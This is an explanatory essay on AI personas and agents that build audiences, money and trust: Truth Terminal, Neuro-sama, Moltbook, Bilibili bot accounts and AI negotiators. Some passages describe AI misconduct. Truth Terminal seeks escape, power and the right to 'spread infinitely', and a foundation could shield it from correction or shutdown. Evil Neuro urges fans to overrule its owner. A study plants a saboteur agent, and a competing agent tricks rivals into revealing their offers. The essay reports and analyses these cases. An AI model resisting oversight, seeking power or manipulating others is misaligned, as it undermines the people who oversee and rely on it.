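| Meta | Personal Facebook profiles are for real people, but Meta has made AI characters of its own | Removed its 28 characters in January 2025 |
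| Bilibili | Asks AI accounts to identify themselves and limit their posting | Is surveying users before it takes further measures |

Luna belongs to a company called Virtuals Protocol. According to *AI agent accounts on Bilibili and beyond* (Lucia, 2026), the company let Luna post and talk to followers by itself, and said it could also manage a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent as open about being an AI as Luna would break LinkedIn's rules just by having a profile. X permits Luna's account, but Virtuals Protocol keeps Luna's followers there only as long as X's rules allow it.

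By contrast, Meta was both the platform and the principal for its AI characters. In 2023 it gave 28 of them profiles on Facebook and Instagram, where people could follow and message them. It later explained that humans had managed the profiles as part of an experiment. Meta took the profiles down after users questioned the characters and complained that they could not block them. Because the company controlled the records, accounts, personas and models, the characters did not depend on a vendor or rival platform, but Meta still could not make people want them in their feeds.

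A ban on AI profiles also gives operators a reason to hide that an account is run by an AI. Kyle was easy to identify because it was famous for being an AI, but an agent with an ordinary name and a plausible face might have lasted longer. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier, complained that websites treat honest bots no better than those that hide. Labelling rules avoid part of this problem by allowing accounts that disclose they are AI. But where a label makes people less willing to buy or donate, some operators will leave it off unless the platform can catch them.

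### AI accounts on Bilibili

Bilibili, a Chinese video site, had to deal with far more AI accounts than LinkedIn did. In the autumn of 2026, fans began using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose logo is a whale, to run their own versions of a character known as Whale Girl or Big Fat Fish. By late November, according to 三易生活's *B站发布治理意见征询，是时候给“大肥鱼”立规矩了* (2026), accounts with a blue-haired maid as their picture filled the comment sections, where they tagged, chatted with and praised one another. Some people enjoyed them. Lucia reports that the first video from an account named "DeepSeek Whale Girl in Operation" drew more than three million views.

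Accounts like these can generate a huge number of comments among themselves. Ratliff saw this on a small scale when he joked about a company offsite. Each message from his agents triggered another, and in two hours they exchanged more than 150 about venues and dates. They used up $30 of credit before he shut them down.

Suppose that each comment by an AI account draws an average of 0.8 replies from other AI accounts. One comment then leads to a total of

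1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

comments. At 0.95 replies the total is 20. At one reply or more, the sum has no limit, and the thread is likely to grow until someone steps in or the credit runs out. A modest limit on how often each account may reply can therefore remove most of the comments, if it brings the average down from just under one.

Bilibili asked for similar restraint on 20 November. DoNews' *B站就AI智能体账号征询治理意见* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports that the site called on AI accounts to state that they are AI in prominent places such as their names and signatures, to post at a reasonable rate, and to avoid disturbing conversations between real people. Bilibili published a questionnaire at the same time and plans further measures based on the answers.

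Some viewers installed a browser extension before the results were in. The extension, called the "Big Fat Fish Removal Plan", marks, collapses or hides comments from accounts it suspects of being AI. One click removes the considerate accounts along with the worst ones, as with the unsubscribe link for iLands agents.

The shared character also means that a ban would hurt an account's owner more than its viewers. A viewer who likes Big Fat Fish can find another account with the same name, picture and manner. The hobbyist who ran the banned account loses its followers and has no claim to a character that thousands of other people could copy. Trust in an individual account would have to come from something the copies lacked, such as good videos or a memory of past conversations.

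View counts and comment totals are weak evidence of such trust. Lucia cites a study that compared an AI-only social network with one that people use. The AI agents posted more, but 99.83% of their 232,858 mentions of outside accounts pointed to profiles that did not exist, so only about 400 could have reached anyone.

### Whose audience Moltbook's agents had

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a discussion site much like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Some of its agents wrote that they were conscious, founded religions or published manifestos against humanity. Lucia points out that people can tell an agent what to post, or pose as one. The agents may therefore have had a principal's help in winning their large human audience, although the news media reported that they had decided to do these things themselves.

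*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to separate the two by looking at when accounts posted. An autonomous agent runs on a schedule, so its posts tend to come at regular intervals unless a person steps in to prompt it. For example, gaps of 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9 hours between posts suggest a timer, while gaps of five minutes, 40 minutes and nine hours suggest that someone is giving instructions. The study traced the viral phenomena to the accounts that started them and found that none of those accounts had a clearly autonomous posting pattern.

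The study also used an interruption, after which people had to restore their agents' access by hand. Content that depended on human effort disappeared, while content that agents could spread by themselves persisted. Every phenomenon that humans had started became less common, by a factor of 2.48 to 7.22. The study concludes that the famous posts were probably human performances staged through AI.

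The decline is weaker evidence than the timing, since most things that go viral fade within weeks, whoever started them. Timing can mislead too. Kyle's posts, one every two days, would look autonomous by this test, although Ratliff had set them up. An agent that wakes whenever an email arrives would look irregular even if nobody was prompting it. An account without a clearly autonomous pattern is not necessarily under human direction, because it may have posted too rarely to show one. Still, the finding means that Moltbook's best-known posts can't be used as evidence that AI agents can attract a mass following unaided.

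If a person came up with the idea for a viral post, they could give their next idea to a different agent and lose only the old account's name. The operator would have more reason to keep the agent and its notes if the idea was the agent's own. Readers can't tell from the posts alone who had the idea. Ratliff makes a similar point about AI experiments in general, that without the full prompt nobody knows how much of an agent's behaviour is staged. Operators on Moltbook could publish their prompts and logs, but if one of them had told an agent to found a religion and it became famous for doing so, they would have little reason to reveal the instruction.

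## Truth Terminal and Neuro-sama: AI personas with large followings

Andy Ayrey, an artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, has described in interviews how he steers his AI bot, Truth Terminal. By October 2025, the bot had nearly 250,000 followers on X, and strangers had sent it cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars. Neuro-sama, an AI that plays games, sings and chats on the streaming site Twitch, has about a million followers there. Both followings formed around a persona, and a human holds the passwords for each. But Ayrey hopes that Truth Terminal will one day own itself, while Vedal, the programmer behind Neuro-sama, runs it openly as his own project.

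### How Truth Terminal became rich

Truth Terminal grew out of an experiment called the Infinite Backrooms, in which Ayrey let chatbots talk to each other in endless loops. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that one conversation, with some goading from Ayrey, produced the scripture of a mock religion. The religion worshipped Goatse, an obscene picture that internet pranksters have tricked people into viewing since about 1999.

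Ayrey made Truth Terminal by further training a version of Llama, an open model from Meta, on his own chats with Claude Opus. He had used these chats to try to get Claude to say things it shouldn't, and also as a diary about memes, past relationships and psychedelics. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* adds that the bot often wrote about "memetic fitness", the ability of ideas to spread through a culture.

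The bot first posted on X on 17 June 2024. A month later, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and a large investment firm, asked about its goals and what money it needed, according to IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*. The bot replied that it wanted hardware, technical support, a stipend for Ayrey and "a chance to escape into the wild". Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which he later called a grant with no strings attached. Ayrey says Andreessen checked with him privately before sending the money that the bot was truly autonomous. Andreessen did not respond to the BBC's questions, so the only account of that check is Ayrey's.

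On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account with few followers answered one of the bot's posts about Goatse with a link to a new cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. It was a *memecoin*, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, whose price depends mostly on hype. Anyone can create one, and *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) traces GOAT to an anonymous user of the website pump.fun. Ayrey asked Truth Terminal several times whether it endorsed the coin. It endorsed it every time, and he approved the post.

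That month, the Daily Dot described the bot as an AI about to become a crypto millionaire "all on its own", then added "Or… not", because the money was coming from memecoin traders.

| Date | What it was worth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Grant of $50,000 in bitcoin | Walker |
| October 2024 | 63,400 followers and a wallet of almost $500,000 | Daily Dot |
| October 2024 | All GOAT coins together worth over $500 million | *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* |
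| November 2024 | All GOAT coins together worth over $1 billion | Walker |
| Early 2025 | Wallet at its peak, more than $66 million | Walker |
| October 2025 | Nearly 250,000 followers; all GOAT coins worth about $80 million | Walker |

The peak is uncertain because the same article also puts it at about $50 million. By October 2025 GOAT had lost more than 90% of its highest value, and the wallet had probably lost much of its value too.

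### Attention and money

Truth Terminal sold nothing, but memecoin owners sent it free coins in the hope of a mention. Owners profit when a coin's price rises, and praise from the subject of the coin's joke can raise it. When Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, the price rose, which made the coins already in its wallet more valuable and gave owners of other coins more reason to send some. The iLands agents, by contrast, wrote to strangers asking for $20 and mostly got nothing. Truth Terminal's audience included speculators who expected to make money from its posts, which is a much stronger motive than sympathy.

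Ayrey says neither he nor the bot created the coins that made them rich. But both praised GOAT online, and people sent coins to Ayrey's wallet as well as the bot's, so he gained from an endorsement he had approved.

The quoted value of such a wallet is higher than what its owner could get by selling the coins. Suppose a coin trades through an automated pool that contains 10 million coins and $10 million, and the pool sets its price so that the product of the two numbers stays constant. The price is $1, so a wallet with another 10 million coins appears to be worth $10 million. If the owner sells all of them, the pool ends up with 20 million coins and $5 million, so the owner receives only $5 million and the price falls to 25 cents. Traders who see a famous bot selling would probably sell too, and then the owner would get even less.

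### How autonomous the bot was

Truth Terminal runs on a program that Ayrey calls World Interface, which lets it open applications, browse the web and talk to other AIs. It reads its feed on X and writes possible replies, but cannot post them without Ayrey. He also decides whom it interacts with. If a reply would do real harm, for example by inciting a riot, he prompts it for more until he gets a better one. Otherwise he tries to pick the reply that best represents what the AI intends, and he told the BBC that he "can't cheat" and has to let it tweet.

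Picking among replies can greatly change what the account posts, even when the model stays the same. Suppose one reply in ten praises a certain coin, and Ayrey picks each post from five replies. If he picked at random, 10% of the posts would praise the coin. If he chose such a reply whenever one came up, 41% would. If he avoided them whenever he could, one post in 100,000 would. As on Moltbook, followers can't tell from the published posts how he is choosing.

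The GOAT endorsement is better evidence about the model, because Ayrey looked at several answers and they agreed. If the bot had been as likely to refuse as to endorse, the chance of four endorsements in a row would have been only one in 16. Still, the endorsement is not surprising, since the coin was named after Goatse, which the bot was obsessed with.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. An AI has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if nobody can stop it from running. Owning a cryptocurrency wallet gives an AI neither, since its operator can still shut down the model or the servers. Truth Terminal had some intelligence autonomy in what it wrote but no execution autonomy, because Ayrey could decline to publish it.

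Ayrey's power over the money was more limited. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* reports that he had no direct access to the bot's wallet, which then held about $37.5 million. Withdrawals needed approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council, so the bot could not make one by itself. How well this protects the money from Ayrey depends on how independent the council's members are of him.

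On 29 October 2024, while Ayrey was on holiday in Thailand, hackers took over his personal X account for three days and used it to promote a memecoin of their own. He says they had posed as him and sent forged documents to the company that managed his web domain. Some people suspected Ayrey of staging the hack to profit from the coin, but a well-regarded independent investigator supported his account and linked the attack to a larger hacking operation. Truth Terminal's own account and wallets were safe. The hackers had not needed them, because traders were used to treating Ayrey's posts as news about the bot.

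### A legal body for an AI

In early 2025 Ayrey set up the Truth Collective. He intends it to be a non-profit that owns the bot's wallets, intellectual property and other digital assets until the law allows AIs to own property and pay taxes. He was still building the foundation that October. His long-term aim is for the bot to "own itself" and answer to nobody else's expectations.

He thinks it would be irresponsible to let Truth Terminal loose at once. He compares it to a badly behaved dog that he has to keep in line, and sees himself as its custodian while it is young. He expects other people to give AIs money and an audience purely as a grift, so he wants to use the attention to show them, and future AIs, what good stewardship looks like. He also argues that whether AI behaves morally depends on the people who deal with it as well as on its training.

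A foundation would have some practical advantages, whatever one thinks of AI rights. It could keep the bot's assets separate from Ayrey's, outlast him, and publish accounts showing donors where their coins went. An ordinary charity with a stated purpose could do all of this without promising to hand control to the AI.

Fabian Stelzer, who founded a platform for building AI agents, doubts that there is anyone to hand it to. He told the BBC that today's models do nothing between prompts and have no desires. He thinks Truth Terminal's followers are like an audience suspending disbelief, which may be good practice for a time when an AI does act on its own and have desires. Some philosophers would say he is too sure, but a foundation would have a problem even if he were wrong. Truth Terminal has posted that it is probably a person, but it has also claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey. The trustees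 would have to decide which of these statements to take seriously, and anyone who could retrain the model or rewrite its instructions could change what it asked for.

Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, objects that the project points to how people will soon use such tools, "to convince people to send their owners money", though he doesn't accuse Ayrey of anything illegal. An organization that holds the money in the AI's name could make this easier, since donors may give more readily to a character than to its owner.

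Another objection concerns safety. An organisation with a duty to protect an AI's autonomy has a reason to resist anyone who wants to correct the AI or switch it off, and with millions of dollars it can pay lawyers to help. Truth Terminal would have gained this protection without scheming, because people gave it money and a man who believed in it drew up the legal papers.

Some of the bot's statements sound like power-seeking. Its website lists investing in stocks and property among its goals, and in one post it demanded the right to "spread infinitely" across the internet. But its stated goals also include planting a lot of trees and buying Marc Andreessen. A model trained on one man's attempts to make a chatbot misbehave would be likely to write such things anyway, and Ayrey may have favoured the most dramatic replies when choosing among them. The replies he rejected would be better evidence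 of power-seeking, especially if the bot repeatedly brought up money and escape unprompted.

### Neuro-sama's audience

Neuro-sama is a *VTuber*, a streamer who appears as an animated character. Most VTubers are played by a person, but a language model generates Neuro-sama's words and a speech program reads them aloud. The character on screen is an anime-style girl. Her creator, who is British and goes by the pseudonym Vedal, often joins the stream, appearing as a small turtle. The AI began talking to viewers on 19 December 2022. In March 2023, Vedal added a "twin sister", Evil Neuro, with a different voice and personality.

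*Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (2025) reported that Neuro-sama had 845,000 Twitch followers. The count was 876,000 in January 2026, according to Design Observer (2026), and about 1.01 million by late 2026. Neuro-sama also had 1.13 million followers on the Chinese site Bilibili. A concert in Los Angeles is planned for 19 December 2026.

The largest payments come during an annual birthday event, a marathon stream that viewers can prolong by buying subscriptions. Twitch's "hype train" counter climbs through levels while viewers keep buying subscriptions and Bits, units of virtual currency worth one cent each to the streamer. Neuro-sama has broken the record for the highest level three times.

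| Date | Level | Subscriptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 111 | 84,904 | 1,201,225 |
| 23 December 2025 | 123 | 118,989 | 1,000,073 |
| Early January 2026 | 126 | 126,273 | 1,194,921 |

Tubefilter (2025) estimated that the first record earned the channel nearly $212,000 from subscriptions and $12,000 from Bits, assuming the cheapest subscription at $4.99 and an even split with Twitch. On the same assumptions, subscriptions in the third record would have earned about $315,000. A games company had paid for more than 18,000 of the subscriptions in the first record as a promotion, which ended before the later records.

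Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026) reported that by early January 2026 the channel had more active subscriptions than any other on Twitch. They peaked that month at 343,215, the third-highest figure in the site's history. These totals are a weaker measure of audience size than they appear, because one viewer can buy subscriptions as gifts for others. According to Spilled's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform's most-subscribed channel*, the total rose from about 7,500 to more than 150,000 in five days, and when it stood at roughly 162,000, around 158,000 were gifts. A fairly small group of generous fans could have paid for most of them.

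### Why fans care about an AI

*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of Neuro-sama's fans. It draws on a survey of 334 fans, interviews with 12 and about 20 hours of chat. Of the survey respondents, 99% were fond of Neuro-sama and 98% found its streams comforting. Those results were almost guaranteed, because recruitment ran largely through fan groups and offered a Neuro-sama plush toy as a prize. The fans' answers about what they thought they were fond of are more informative.

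In the survey, 72% of fans called Neuro-sama a technical project by excellent developers, but about as many called it a virtual friend (70%) or an "electronic daughter" (69%). Fewer than half saw it as a program to test and explore. Telling these fans that Neuro-sama is an AI would have no effect, because they already know and it is part of the attraction.

Fans of a human VTuber know that the character is played by a performer with a separate life, who may slip out of role or quit. Neuro-sama has no such performer. One fan said that it "never breaks character", and Ye and colleagues conclude that fans judge it by how consistent it is rather than how human it seems. *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes another study of what makes the AI seem authentic, based on 15 months of streams. Viewers enjoyed Neuro-sama's technical errors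 because they showed openly that it was an AI.

Fans also paid for different things. Ye and colleagues compared the paid messages sent to Neuro-sama with those sent to two human VTubers, Filian and Camila. Neuro-sama received about 41 an hour and each of the humans about 12. In about 85% of the messages to Neuro-sama, the sender was trying to steer the show, for instance by asking what it remembered about them, whereas more than half of the messages to the humans were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done. Neuro-sama's income from these messages also varied less from stream to stream, perhaps because viewers who pay to make the AI do things have less need of a special occasion.

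Of the fans surveyed, 42% had paid at some point. Among those who had paid, 81% wanted to express affection for Neuro-sama and 77% wanted to support Vedal and his work, so at least 58% gave both reasons (81 + 77 − 100). If Vedal sold the AI to a company, with every file and password, many fans would lose one of their two reasons to pay. Fans are partly attached to the human principal, which was much less clear for Ada's donors or Kyle Law's connections.

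### What happened when Vedal changed the AI

Vedal has changed nearly every part of Neuro-sama without visibly losing audience. The most abrupt change followed a two-week Twitch ban in January 2023 for "hateful conduct", after the AI had made remarks that included doubts about the Holocaust. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) puts its following at the time at nearly 100,000. Vedal tightened the speech filters, began selecting training data by hand, and used the break to upgrade the AI. Neuro-sama swore less after returning, and ten days later had almost 140,000 followers, about 40% more than before the ban.

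The rise shows that the sudden change in behaviour did not drive viewers away in large numbers. Viewers did not necessarily prefer the milder version, because news coverage of the ban may also have drawn people in.

Neuro-sama's appearance has also changed, starting with a free, ready-made avatar. An original design replaced it in May 2023, another followed in December 2024, and a three-dimensional version arrived in November 2025. The 2024 design debuted on the first day of the birthday event, which drew 35,503 simultaneous viewers, Neuro-sama's largest Twitch audience up to then. Some of those viewers would have come for the birthday even without a new design.

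Neuro-sama's voice and model were upgraded gradually, and many viewers saw these technical updates as the growth of a mind. A long-time viewer told Ye and colleagues that "various small upgrades in intelligence, personality, voice" made the AI's growth easy to see. Another insisted that "the core Neuro-sama is still there, inside her". Hu and Freeman analysed 1,891 comments on a fan channel and also found that viewers enjoyed watching its personality develop.

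Vedal encourages this reading. He holds regular developer streams where he fixes the AI's code in front of the audience and takes suggestions for changes. Viewers who watched an upgrade being made, and perhaps asked for it, have less reason to feel that someone took their favourite away. ChatGPT users had no part in the decision to retire GPT-4o, and many of them fought it.

None of this measures what would happen if Vedal replaced the model overnight with one that sounded different. Ada's charity could divide its donors into groups, but everyone at a livestream watches the same show, so Vedal would have no comparison group. The fans interviewed were also the ones who had stayed, since someone who disliked the new voice in 2024 and stopped watching would be hard to reach through a fan group in 2025.

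### Who holds what

| Layer | Truth Terminal | Neuro-sama |
|---|---|---|
| Contact record | Followers on X; the public ledger shows which wallets sent coins, without names | Followers and subscribers on Twitch, Bilibili and YouTube |
| Account | Ayrey approves every post | Vedal runs the channels |
| Persona | Ayrey wants the Truth Collective to own it | Vedal, with help from artists and musicians |
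| Model | An open model that Ayrey trained further | A system whose workings Vedal keeps secret |
| Money | A wallet that needs approval from Ayrey and a council | Payments to Vedal's channels |

Ayrey is less likely than most principals to lose access to the model his bot runs on. Meta published Llama for anyone to download, so he can keep a copy running even if the company stops supporting it. He depends more on X than on Meta, because the bot built nearly all of its following there. Vedal's audience is spread over three sites, so a second Twitch ban would hurt him less than the first.

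The wallet would also have survived if X had closed Truth Terminal's account, though the coins in it might have been worth much less without a famous bot to promote them.

### What a password cannot change

Suppose a streamer earns $50,000 a month from an AI persona and could save $5,000 a month by moving to a cheaper model. The streamer holds every account and can switch without anyone's permission, but will lose money if the new model cuts income by more than a tenth. The same calculation applies to a change that makes the AI safer but duller. Such a change may cost more when the audience is more attached to the persona.

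Neuro-sama's fans have already taken sides over how Vedal treats his AIs. Many thought Evil Neuro got a poorer birthday stream than its sister, and Ye and colleagues report that the dispute turned some viewers into Evil Neuro's "protectors". One said the dispute had made them a firm member of "the swarm", as the fans call themselves. People who see Evil Neuro as a neglected daughter will judge Vedal as they would judge a father, and might not forgive him for deleting it to save money on computing. Fans can also act together, as they did when they bought most of the space on a shared artboard that a YouTuber had opened to show many creators' work.

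In January 2026 Evil Neuro led an attempt to break the hype train record again. It reached only level 72, but brought in so many subscriptions that Vedal came on the stream and asked fans to "Give it a rest", according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record*. FinalBoss' *Evil Neuro just pushed an AI VTuber channel into Twitch's top 3* reports that Evil Neuro then pleaded for more time and asked whether it wasn't "a bit cruel" to stop there. An AI that asks thousands of devoted fans to overrule its owner would be worrying in another setting, but Evil Neuro was in character, every extra subscription earned Vedal money, and the marathon ended the next day.

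Truth Terminal's supporters also had money at stake, since anyone who owned GOAT could lose money if the bot changed the subject. Investors studied each post by the bot or Ayrey for hints about the price, and some flooded both accounts with accusations of fraud. If Ayrey had retrained the bot to drop Goatse, he would have faced holders of a coin once worth a billion dollars, including any who had never found the bot funny. Vedal needed only to end a stream, but Ayrey may need the trustees' consent to do anything comparable once a foundation owns Truth Terminal's assets and has promised to respect the bot's wishes.

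## Agents that negotiate: trust between repeat bargaining partners

A supplier that misjudges a buyer may ship goods and never get paid. In a single deal, the supplier can protect itself with a contract and a deposit, and then it cares mainly about the price. If it expects to sell to the same buyer every quarter, it also cares whether the buyer is known to keep its word, because with a trusted buyer it can skip the deposit and spend less on lawyers. A negotiator who earns this trust has built social capital. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

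### Why repeated deals reward honesty

Suppose a buyer makes $10,000 from each honest deal with a supplier. It could cheat once, for example by inventing a defect and refusing to pay the full bill, and make an extra $15,000. The supplier would find out and never deal with it again. Let d be what a dollar from the next deal is worth today, given interest and the chance that there will be no next deal. The future deals that the buyer would lose are worth

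$10,000 × (d + d² + d³ + …) = $10,000 × d / (1 − d)

They are worth $90,000 if d is 0.9, so cheating would be foolish, but only $10,000 if d is 0.5, so cheating pays. The buyer breaks even when d is 0.6.

A forgiving supplier has less protection against cheating. With d at 0.9, a buyer that misses only one deal loses $9,000, less than it gained by cheating. Missing two deals costs it $17,100. The supplier also has to know whom to blame. If it blames the buyer's AI agent and then deals with a replacement agent, the buyer loses nothing. Formal reputation records are meant to fix this weakness.

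People behave better towards partners they will meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. People cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when their partners changed. Most of the language models showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated every time, while Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). A supplier might safely trust an agent that runs on a model like Qwen, but only because the model cooperates with everyone. A long relationship would not make the agent more trustworthy, and the agent's principal would be easy to cheat.

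### A competition between AI negotiators

The largest study of AI negotiators covers only single encounters. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The competition took place in February 2025, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The final paper covers more than 180,000 negotiations. The first version covers about 120,000 and gives the detailed rankings.

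The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on winning). Warmer agents did better on all the main measures. They reached more deals, and their counterparts were more satisfied. Dominant agents took more for themselves when they reached a deal, but they and their counterparts created less value together.

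| Agent | Its instructions | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| NegoMate | Prepare thoroughly before each negotiation | Won overall; reached a deal 81% of the time; 93rd percentile for value claimed and 97th for the other side's satisfaction |
| Inject+Voss | Trick the other agent into revealing its best offer | Claimed the most value; bottom 4% for the other side's satisfaction |
| Therapist 2.0 | Build rapport, then use what it learns to get a good deal | Did well on deals, value and satisfaction |
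| The Art of the Deal | Win by ruthless tactics | Other agents often walked away, so it struggled to claim value |

Participants chose how warm to make their agents, so people who wrote better instructions in general may also have preferred warmth. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and cannot realistically walk away. A small supplier that depends on Walmart could easily be in that position.

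### Satisfaction as a sign of future business

The competition measured the other side's satisfaction because a satisfied partner is more likely to want another deal. *What do People Value when they Negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu) found that people judge a negotiation by its practical result, how they feel about themselves, the process and the relationship. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated twice. Those who felt better about the first negotiation were keener to deal with the same person again, while economic results from the first negotiation did not predict this. Those who felt better also did better in the second negotiation, even after the researchers controlled for results in the first.

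In the competition, however, satisfaction is a weak proxy for future business. AI agents gave the ratings, and they did not have to face the consequences of the deal or decide whether to come back. The agents that fell for Inject+Voss's trick rated it badly, but without a record of what had happened they would probably fall for it again. Even people who want another deal don't always make one. A supplier may leave a buyer it likes for a better price, or stay with one it dislikes because it needs the business.

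Satisfied people may also have done badly without realising it. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one of them, an agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, which its principal had allowed.

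Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without real exchanges. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The same person made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, and the average price was about $20. The same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

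The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. In the repeated game, the threat of losing future deals deters exploitation only if the victim finds out, so a firm with a weaker model could overpay the same partner for years without the relationship suffering.

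The negotiating instructions employees gave their agents mattered much less than the model the agents ran on. Aggressive instructions did not significantly improve prices or the chance of a sale after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In the competition, where every agent ran on the same model, instructions made a large difference. These results do not necessarily conflict, because 69 people are too few to rule out a modest effect and the competitors had refined their instructions carefully.

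In Project Deal, one employee asked Claude to be nice because the other traders were his coworkers and he did not want them to think of him as a haggler. He evidently expected them to judge him, rather than Claude, by how his agent behaved. Conditions were unusually favourable to trust, though, because the traders worked for the same company and handed over the goods in person.

### Agents that buy from suppliers

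A company that negotiates with its suppliers through an AI agent has to choose between a better price now and goodwill later. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with business students and one with professional negotiators. The participants played suppliers, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. A competitive chatbot got bigger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner. Suppliers trusted a collaborative chatbot more, were more satisfied with the result and were more eager to deal with it again.

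The repeated game shows how much that goodwill could be worth. Suppose a competitive agent makes the buyer $13,000 on each deal and a collaborative one makes it $10,000. If the collaborative agent keeps d at 0.9, its deals with the supplier are worth $100,000 in total, including the first. The competitive agent beats this only if d stays above 0.87, so a slightly higher chance of losing the supplier would cancel out a 30% gain on each deal. Herold and colleagues measured the desire to deal again, not how many suppliers would leave.

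Companies seem to be using these agents first where they have little goodwill to lose. The software company Pactum sells agents that negotiate with suppliers too numerous for human buyers to reach, while the buyers keep the most important accounts. In an interview in Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum responded to the worry about damaged relationships by saying that these suppliers previously got no attention at all. The argument is reasonable, though Pactum has an interest in making it. Givzey's AI fundraisers have a similar role.

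Some automated bargaining involves established partners. *Agent-based persuasion model with concessions dependent on emotion and time beliefs* describes a Chinese logistics company that bought about 15,000 tonnes of coal from the same wholesaler every few months. Each time, the two companies sent teams to negotiate price and quality, which often took a day or two. The buyer agreed to try an automated system. It could save time, but the teams would stop meeting, and a team that knows the other side well may hear about a coming shortage before anyone else.

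### What an agent remembers about its partners

Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, found that earlier profitable or unprofitable dealings changed people's feelings, motives and opening positions in the next negotiation. An AI agent, by contrast, can leave a hostile negotiation and start the next one with its manner unchanged, as *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points out. This helps when the next partner has done nothing wrong, but an agent with no record of past dealings would also treat a supplier that cheated it last month like a new one.

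*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trust scores could serve as agents' memory between negotiations. Five agents, representing organisations such as a company and a ministry, negotiated over 20 projects, one after another. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each project the agents scored one another, and only the scores carried over to the next. In the main setting, by the fifth project, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments.

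The scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements, although the honest agents could have passed a deal every time without the saboteur's vote. These agents accepted proposals from trusted partners more often, but kept rejecting acceptable deals in the hope of better ones. Instructions on how to use the scores helped some agents. In one setting, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement 68.5% of the time with scores and instructions, compared with 45.5% without either. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at most 16 percentage points.

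Each score was attached to an organisation's name, so if the ministry had changed its model halfway through, the new model would have inherited the trust or distrust that the old one had earned.

An agent's sense of a particular person is harder to transfer. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), an agent that kept learning to read its partner's emotions did slightly better than a generic version. Its partners' concessions rose by 9 percentage points, but their results did not change significantly. A firm that changes vendors may lose what the agent learned, though a partner who knew the agent was reading their emotions might welcome that loss.

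### Whom the supplier trusts

A supplier could trust the firm that pays the bill, the named agent it talks to, or the model behind that agent. No published study appears to have measured how suppliers divide their trust among the three. Herold and colleagues reported trust in a chatbot, but in a simulation where no firm had to pay a real bill.

Under contract law, when an agent acts with a firm's authority and the supplier knows which firm it represents, the contract binds the firm, its principal, and "the agent vanishes", as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) puts it. If the agent does not disclose its principal, the supplier can treat the agent as if it were the principal, but that would not help much if the agent is an AI with no money.

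Repeat partners do things for each other that no contract requires. A supplier might rush an order because the buyer's agent promised to make up for it next quarter. If the buyer then replaces the agent, the new one can keep the promise only if it is in the notes it receives and the buyer allows it. A supplier that has seen one such promise go unkept will probably ask for the next one in writing.

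Trust in a named agent is most plausible where one agent works for many firms. Vertice (2026) sells an agent called Ana that negotiates software purchases. Vertice says Ana has handled $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations, or about $125,000 each. If 50 customers of one software seller used Ana, and each renewed its contract once a year, the seller would deal with Ana about once a week. It would then have more reason to stay on good terms with Ana than with any one customer. Ana's reputation would belong largely to Vertice, and a client that left Vertice would lose the use of it.

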